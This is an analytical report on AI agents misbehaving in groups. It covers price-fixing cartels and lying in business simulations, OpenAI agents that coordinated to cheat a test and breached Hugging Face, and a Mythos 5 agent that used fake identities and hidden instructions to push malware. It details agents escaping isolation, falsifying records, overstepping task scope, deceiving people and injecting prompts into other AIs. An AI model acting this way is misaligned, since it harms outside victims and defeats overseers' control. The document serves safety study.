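Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, but seemingly because it feared the consequences. It once turned down an agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". In another run, it remembered that rivals could report it for unfair behaviour, decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. The older Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. A model that holds back only for fear of punishment has no reason to do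 so when it expects to get away with it. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model may avoid what people would easily detect more than what does the most harm.

The misconduct didn't reliably help the models win. Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it finished behind both. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Sol narrowly won its round after betraying its partners. A cartel still overcharges customers for as long as it lasts, even if the seller that started it loses.

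### Whether training caused the misconduct

Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the lying, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Opus 4.7 received this training and that Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. This explanation is plausible, because a model that earns high scores for competing successfully against agents that lie to it and pressure it may learn to do business the same way.

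The deception apparently disappeared in Opus 4.8, since Andon Labs could find no cases of it. But the model still threatened its rivals and still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. Anthropic's decision therefore seems to have fixed much of the problem but not all of it, although Anderson writes that the behaviours disappeared.

The improvement may have other causes, because the business component was not the only difference between Opus 4.8's training and its predecessor's. Opus 4.8 was also worse at running its business. Andon Labs found that it often left its machine mostly empty and kept rewriting the same strategy notes. On its highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which forced it to condense its memory more than twice as often. A model that keeps losing track of its plans may also be less able to carry out a long deception. The clearest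 test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the business component and one without, and run both in the Arena.

Fable 5, released less than two weeks later, began lying to suppliers again. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to collusion, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, though Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the extra collusion. The relapse would support Anthropic's explanation if the company had put the business component back into Fable 5. If Anthropic left it out again, something else must be able to produce the same behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's betrayal needs a separate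 explanation because OpenAI trained that model.

Leaving out the training may also have made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice what Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 acknowledges that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection, but says Anthropic's other safeguards close this gap in practice. A review, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, considers the missing training the likely cause.

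Developers may therefore face a trade-off between models that exploit other agents and models that other agents can exploit. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 in the Arena and never accepted Fable 5's invitations to collude, so the trade-off may not be strict. Separately, Anderson warns that an agent trained to resist pressure from other agents may hold more firmly to its current goal and so be harder for people to correct. He also doubts that using another AI to penalise misconduct during training would solve the problem. A model has an incentive to learn to hide its cheating as long as cheating raises its score.

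### Strong bargainers against weak ones

An AI can also gain an advantage over another by negotiating better, without breaking any rules. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone.

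Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent was Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic carried out the deals from only one run, an all-Opus one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. So nobody lost money by having the weaker agent, but the mixed runs show what would have happened if their deals had been real.

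Employees with Haiku would have got worse deals than those with Opus. Across 161 items that sold in more than one run, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so these differences were substantial. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling, with the same buyer and seller each time. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

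When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, versus $18.63 when it sold to another Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model, so it may partly reflect which items were sold.

The employees didn't notice that Haiku had put them at a disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

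The experiment shows that an agent can accept poor terms from a more capable one without its user realising. It isn't evidence that an AI would start a harmful scheme, because these agents were only doing what their users had asked. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic chose not to make the market especially competitive. With strangers and larger sums at stake, the stronger side would have more reason to exploit its advantage.

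Anthropic also looked at whether users could get better results by telling their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but this was almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the tougher instructions had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received, and they didn't significantly reduce what buyers paid either.

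## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In the experiments on delegation and competition, researchers put the agents in touch with each other, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working alone found each other during a security test. They divided up the work of cheating on the test, which led them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human asked them to do any of this, so the attack is evidence about what agents do on their own initiative as well as what they do when asked. It is also unusually well documented, because OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

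*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as their investigation, 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

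### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate that the intended weakness can't be used to break into 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI's models had never produced the right answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If a similar share of the tasks is impossible, the models must have passed some impossible ones, perhaps by cheating. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

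From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI left out the cybersecurity filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that its products have. It also didn't run the monitors that read agents' reasoning. The agents got past their isolation, obtained flags without solving the tasks and learned to falsify parts of their own records.

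OpenAI had already missed several chances to notice the problem, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue. Engineers erased the board in early July without recognising its significance, and OpenAI resumed testing.

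### From a request for help to a chain of command

The next message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Many seemed excited to discover the board, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

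About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task arrived. It had a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces part of the name that OpenAI withheld. PHASEONE10841 sent it a dossier of findings so that it could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] decided to find a way to delegate the work and "not own everything".

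It went on to send hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50% of the agents on the board, and 15% would be about 180 agents.

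Nobody had given PHASEONE[big] any authority over the other agents. Its influence seems to have come from its large budget, the notes it had inherited and the others' willingness to accept work from whoever was organising it. It also did some of the work itself. In one early project, it kept one part and gave the others to two agents. Agents that accepted its assignments became its subagents in practice, although OpenAI had given each a separate task.

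The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an effort to fool the program that scored the test. PHASEONE[big] ran projects with that aim but did not lead the attack. The idea of getting into private Hugging Face data seems to have come from PHASEONE10841, which asked whether any agent had a login. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working login credentials on the public internet, probably on the orders of another agent, MARB051. The next morning, 38148c found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and MARB051 set up a place on the board to organise the attack. That afternoon, JAN183411 gained much deeper access. Several agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, then assigned parts of the attack to the rest. PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments but seemed to lose interest when they produced no results.

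Stopping PHASEONE[big] on 10 July would probably not have prevented the attack, because so many other agents were ready to take the lead. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running. But many other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, so losing the coordinators may not have caused the drop.

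The agents also developed a few simple commands, including HOLD, VETO and GO, to keep out of each other's way, and these could strongly influence an agent that was in doubt. OpenAI describes one agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions covered only the target in its own task. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no more right to approve the action than the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns about this assumption of prior approval.

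### Recruits for experiments that could ruin their own tasks

The agents obtained flags for their tasks within hours, but most did not simply submit them. After reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would examine their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen such a flag. PHASEONE[big] was itself poisoned, so it had its own reason to look for a way around the scorer.

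To find out how the scorer worked, agents had to run experiments that could crash their own run or use up their only chance to submit an answer. An agent that took this risk would usually gain nothing, because it would no longer be running when the others learned the result. Agent 49903 devised such an experiment and prepared to run it, but called it off shortly before submitting its work because it estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

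Interest in the idea faded until PHASEONE[big] read the early results, made the idea a priority, and appointed several long-running agents as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and so less to lose, and persuaded them to run the experiments. Some applied considerable pressure.

An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment that would very probably make it fail its own task. It reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective." Later, it tried to delay by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead because it judged that fairness and the value to the others mattered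 more. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm whether it did.

ARVO36861B was probably not much more capable than KAM1196A. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and KAM1196A developed one of the group's most advanced techniques on 11 July. ARVO36861B recruited KAM1196A, or at least got it to agree, by appealing to a promise and to the interests of other agents.

EARLY[big]'s case is more striking because it still had a very large budget. It worried that submitting its work early for the sake of an experiment would forfeit its chance of success. Other agents told it to make the sacrifice immediately, and it then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues discovered this attempt late in their investigation and couldn't determine how it ended.

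The agents' reasoning made sense if their beliefs were true. Suppose, for illustration, that a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment has a 1% chance of revealing something that would let 300 other agents pass. On average, going ahead loses 0.02 passes and gains 3. An agent that cares about the others' scores as much as its own should volunteer.

But OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared. Its scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, and so could the other agents. The experiment would therefore have lost one almost certain pass, and the information could not have helped anybody. ARVO36861B was wrong to say that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, but it seems to have believed this, in which case it was persuading KAM1196A rather than deceiving it. An AI that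 wanted to deceive others could use the same argument.

In some cases, the recruits clearly knew the danger. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent called 53927 agreed, at another agent's urging, to try something that might end its run for good, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Wijk and colleagues found a number of cases where experiments like these crashed or ended the agent's run, so at least some recruits complied. The results were modest. After a series of failures on 10 July, a dozen or more agents helped an agent called URI23816B prepare its experiment, and it sent back one small detail of how the scorer worked.

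### Why agents joined the attack

Agents needed much less persuasion to join the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the main period took part, although some only briefly. These agents were not typical, since most of the tens of thousands OpenAI started never used the board.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label each one's reasons for joining. Most of the 100 had several reasons.

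| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or systems that many agents could use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A chance to reset the target of their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment. Most appear to have joined because they thought the attack might help them pass, which gave coordinators willing helpers to organise. However, the labels record only what agents wrote, so they may miss agents that were influenced by seeing hundreds of others take part but didn't say so. Some did mention this influence, including one that acknowledged the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued because the task was impossible and "peers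 doing it".

The two accounts differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says the search for solutions was a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think about 60% of the 100 agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Both motives served the agents' goal of passing a test, and Wijk and colleagues add that the two were often hard to tell apart.

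Agents also wrote often about their "peers" and the "collective". One thought that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair because other agents had their own tasks and deadlines. Another called a piece of work altruistic because the agent itself would not benefit from it. Agents sometimes traded favours, but far more often they gave away what they had found. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of them holding back to benefit from the others' efforts. This generosity, which would be admirable in a legitimate project, meant that a recruiter could appeal to the good of the group and that credentials found by one agent were soon available to hundreds.

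### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and left. Others refused only particular actions. One agent had the access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and did not do so because of the ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

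One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one complied. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was 38148c, which apparently had scruples about misleading a person but not about breaking into a company's servers, since it had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data.

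Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so the problem wasn't mainly that they had misunderstood their instructions.

Refusals did not stop the attack, because the remaining agents carried on and no agent told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting someone, and none that tried. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority. The earlier calculation about reporting can't by itself explain why hundreds of agents stayed silent, but OpenAI could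 test part of the explanation fairly easily by giving agents an obvious way to reach a person and seeing whether any used it.

### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. The risky experiments are the clearest example. An agent that ends its run to learn something can't use what it learns, so such experiments are useful only when other agents can take over.

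The group's contribution to the attack itself is harder to measure. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to a single agent, although others found the credentials and supplied some of the discoveries. The rest of the 700 often repeated or extended what a few had done. So a single agent, or a handful, might have been able to break in.

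The other agents made it possible to pursue many routes at once, and the attack went from control of a first server to high-level access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also spread access to agents that had not obtained it themselves. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential from the board to read protected data. No controlled comparison shows how much this mattered.

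The group harmed Hugging Face more than it helped itself. Its agents could have earned full marks from the start by submitting their flags, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much of the coordination served the agents' goals and how much distracted them.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. On that day, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's servers. This is a small example of the inheritance that Anderson's argument about selection requires.

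### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

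The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. The counts of motives and of agents that considered reporting are therefore less reliable than the quotations and the broad course of events.

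The records are fairly complete. During the second visit, the researchers had transcripts for only about 30% of the messages about the attack, but OpenAI later provided more, and the researchers estimate that they ended up with records of over 90% of the activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications they found were small tests, though more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

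OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

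They could not query the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The last question is the most relevant to the concern that AI systems could unite against people.

### Tools, persuasion or collective action

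OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that models can now cause a real loss of control. There is a good case for this view, because the agents formed a group that nobody had planned, accepted leaders from among themselves, and attacked an outside company while often acknowledging that they shouldn't. Some agreed to give up their own chance of success for the others. An AI with a much worse aim would need its helpers to do many of the same things.

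One argument against reading the attack as an early attempt at takeover is that its goal was narrow. The agents wanted to pass a test and showed little interest in power for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to evade automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about how to evade people.

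The narrow goal also helps explain why so many agents complied. Nearly all the agents on the board had the same problem, so a trick that helped one would probably have helped the rest. A recruiter with an aim the others didn't share, such as seizing control of a data centre, would have had to offer them something else. It might still have recruited some of them, since the agent with the six-minute deadline readily accepted a stranger's approval. But the 90% who joined the attack are a poor guide to how many would help with a plan that did nothing for them.

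Training probably made the agents more cooperative than other models would be. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication grew out of its multi-agent training. Its retrospective monitoring found that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents could also use the earlier message board while that model was being trained, so they may have learned that contacting others is useful. However, a small minority of the agents that joined the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Nobody has published how many Sol agents were running, so it is unclear whether they were less inclined to join.

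The missing safeguards may explain even more. In a test OpenAI later built, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. The number might be lower still, because the agents' example encouraged others, but one persistent agent would be enough to start a message board. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped only if the team had acted on the alert, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert in June.

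The agents' coordination was often poor, but they corrected some of their weaknesses within hours. They ignored each other's requests to pause, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents were doing this by the end of the day.

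Overall, the attack looks more like collective action than one AI's use of others as tools. Most agents joined for their own reasons, leadership passed from one agent to another, and agents that took orders generally knew what the orders were for. PHASEONE[big] did use other agents in one important sense, by having recruiters find agents that would bear risks for the benefit of the group, including itself. The recruits could refuse, as 49903 had shown by abandoning its own experiment. But KAM1196A had tried to delay before it gave in, and EARLY[big] agreed to give up a large budget based on a mistake that nobody on the board corrected. Their consent was real in that they reasoned their way to it, but most of the reasons came from agents that wanted them to agree.

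## Other cases of agents acting in the world

Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. People played a larger part in other cases, where some were criminals who chose the victims and others were researchers who only set a difficult test. The more a person decided, the less we can learn from the case about what agents would do on their own. But a crime that a person planned can still show whether agents comply, and sometimes whether a group of them does more harm than one.

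### Criminals with many agents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude in a cyber espionage campaign. The hackers chose the targets. Claude broke the work into tasks that looked harmless, and Claude subagents carried them out. Anderson treats this as a clear example of safety that holds for single agents but fails for groups, because Anthropic's monitoring missed the harm once the hackers had spread it over many agents.

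GTG-1002 managed with Claude alone, whereas Jones and colleagues had combined a skilled model with a willing one. The instance that divided up the work must have had more information about the plan than the subagents did, so hiding the aim from the subagents can't fully explain why Claude complied. The public account comes mainly from Anthropic, which could see what the hackers did with Claude but probably less of what they did elsewhere.

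A larger criminal attack came to light in October 2026. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes findings, first reported by Reuters, from Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. A Chinese-speaking hacker used an open-source tool called Cairn to send AI agents against more than 1,200 online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents attacked for about 23 hours and broke into the sites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker John Deere and the appliance maker SharkNinja. Each successful break-in cost about $50 in computing.

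At that price, 100 break-ins cost about $5,000. If each company had one site, the agents failed at roughly eleven of every twelve sites, but an attacker can afford many failures when each attempt costs so little. Fagerland found the agents' methods sophisticated and told Reuters they were beyond what an unskilled hacker could do with ready-made tools.

The number of break-ins is a poor measure of the damage. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held none, but both companies have an interest in playing down a breach. Fagerland observed several criminals using Cairn, and one of them stole credit card details.

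The agents clearly let one person attack far more shops than would have been possible by hand. That doesn't establish that using several agents added harm, because one agent working through the same list might have broken into just as many shops, more slowly. The extra time could have mattered if early victims had warned the others. The reporting also doesn't make clear whether any agent directed the rest or each attacked only the sites it was given.

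### Agents that obeyed strangers

An agent with a law-abiding owner can still do harm, because it may obey somebody else. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own virtual machine, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

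One researcher, who wasn't the owner of an agent called Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but later let slip that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it described as a "nuclear" option. After she confirmed twice, Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail. Ash took some care by asking for confirmation before doing something drastic, but it asked a person who had no authority over the account.

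Shapira and colleagues use this case to illustrate a more general failure to keep track of who may decide what. Other agents gave strangers access they shouldn't have had, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands. Some told their users they had finished a job when they hadn't. Some of the strangers' requests came from human researchers, but an AI could send the same messages, and an agent that can't tell its owner from a stranger would probably obey those too.

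Shapira and colleagues also found that unsafe practices spread from agent to agent and that agents shared defamatory claims with each other. The set-up made such spread easy because every agent could rewrite its own standing instructions. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas spread best when they were saved in such instructions.

Some attacks failed, and the study's timeline marks four cases as defensive and eight as harmful. The researchers were looking for single examples of weakness and didn't try to estimate how often each one occurs. They also let untrusted people message the agents, against the advice of the developers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Many owners may ignore that advice too, but the study can't show how many.

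These agents showed far less initiative than the ones that attacked Hugging Face five months later. The software woke them every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed doing, so they could have worked without supervision, but they rarely did. Ash kept asking for detailed instructions even when its owner had told it to act autonomously, and people started most of what the agents did. Their weakness was that they complied too readily with requests from almost anyone.

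### Pressure on a human maintainer

In July 2026, agents in a British government test attacked outsiders without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had told agents running on seven models to break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI let them use the open internet, as a human attacker could, and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

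One Mythos 5 agent carried out the most serious attack, over more than 30 hours. It couldn't find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for names connected with the exercise. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company's summary of the Institute's technical report, explains that one project happened to have a matching keyword in its name. The agent concluded that this project and two real developers were part of the test. It then hid malicious code in what looked like a routine bug fix and offered it to the project.

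A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent tried to persuade them. It created several false identities and used one to vouch for the code as an independent reviewer. It also emailed the developers under invented names. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and prepared a supporting comment from its second account. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Afterwards it thanked the second account for the verification.

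The maintainer refused the change. The user who had raised the alarm had tested some of the agent's code in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The maintainer seemed to face several people, but a single agent was behind them all. Anderson writes that Anthropic agents coordinated while putting pressure on a maintainer, but this combines two episodes, because the agents coordinated in a separate run. The agent didn't need accomplices to create the appearance of a consensus. An AI that wants to influence people may often find invented supporters more convenient than real ones, because invented supporters can't refuse or report it.

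The agent did, however, try to use other AI systems. It hid instructions in a bug report to get the developers' coding assistants to run its code, though there is no sign that any of them did. It also left a false message for the next AI agent, stating that the change already had approval. Nobody had suggested either move, so this is evidence that an AI may try to take over or deceive other AIs on its own initiative.

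### Accounts left for other agents

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent made its GitHub login public, and agents in later runs found it and used the account. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent leaked the login deliberately so that other agents taking the same test could use it. Chaos Labs writes only that the agent exposed it, and an accidental leak would show no wish to involve anyone else. But AISI also describes public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing what the first agent had left behind, and these can hardly have been accidental.

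The Institute had kept the runs on separate machines and presumably expected them to be independent. But the agents all had internet access and the same problem to solve, so they were likely to search the same parts of GitHub. According to Chaos Labs, the agents that took over the account began to use one of its repositories, or shared folders of code, as a message board. OpenAI's agents had also used a system built for storing software as a message board.

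One of the agents that picked up the login ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the inherited account, registered with several outside services and opened a malicious server to the internet. The attack failed, but it suggests that agents from rival companies can work together without shared training or history, as long as one can read what another has left. Chaos Labs is a weak source for this, and Sol may have treated the login like anything else it found online.

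These agents used the account because it helped them with their own task, and none of them had to follow orders. A recruiter could exploit this by leaving tools that serve its own purposes where other agents might use them. In these runs, the first agent probably got nothing in return.

The sharing also makes it harder to work out how often agents misbehave. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in one of 35. If one agent left an account and three later agents misbehaved only because they found it, the count would be four bad runs, although only one agent had misbehaved on its own initiative. Sol's single bad run seems to be the one in which it inherited the login, so it might have had none without Mythos 5's help.

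### Whether internet access explains it

The agents' circumstances made the attacks more likely. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the permitted network. The Institute hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that instruction had seemed unnecessary with earlier models. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cybersecurity filters began attacking real targets.

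That explains how the agents reached outsiders, but not why they chose to attack them. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other five models' 44 runs of the same exercise, though some of those models may simply have been less capable. Misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behavior either, since AISI reports that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the behavior to both weak operational security and the model itself, citing the model's willingness to take harmful actions and its "motivated reasoning".

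Motivated reasoning here means reaching whatever conclusion lets the task continue. According to iTnews, Mythos 5 considered during the attack whether its surroundings were real, and at one point wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still decided that the developers were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack was an honest mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the Institute (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious change. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary to save space. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator provided the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

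With about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked directly, began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued attacking in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often continued in situations where they acknowledged the harm when asked. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never did.

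Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It relied most on the project's file of instructions for Claude, from which it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent. Many human programmers keep such files because they use Claude to write code. An agent that considers it acceptable to target other AI systems could therefore harm people by mistaking them for AIs, and this mistake will become easier to make as more people work through AI assistants.

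Järviniemi and colleagues note that all the invalid reasons they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that weaker Anthropic models gave fewer such reasons. Both findings are consistent with motivated reasoning, but there may also be a simpler cause. Every replay began with a summary of an attack already under way, and a model may tend to continue whatever its summary describes. If so, subagents could do the same when an orchestrator hands them a half-finished plan. A replay that began before the agent had chosen its target would help distinguish the two explanations.

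### How other models behave

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight other models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether the models would attack outsiders. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model stopped before doing so, they examined its reasoning to find out why.

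| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
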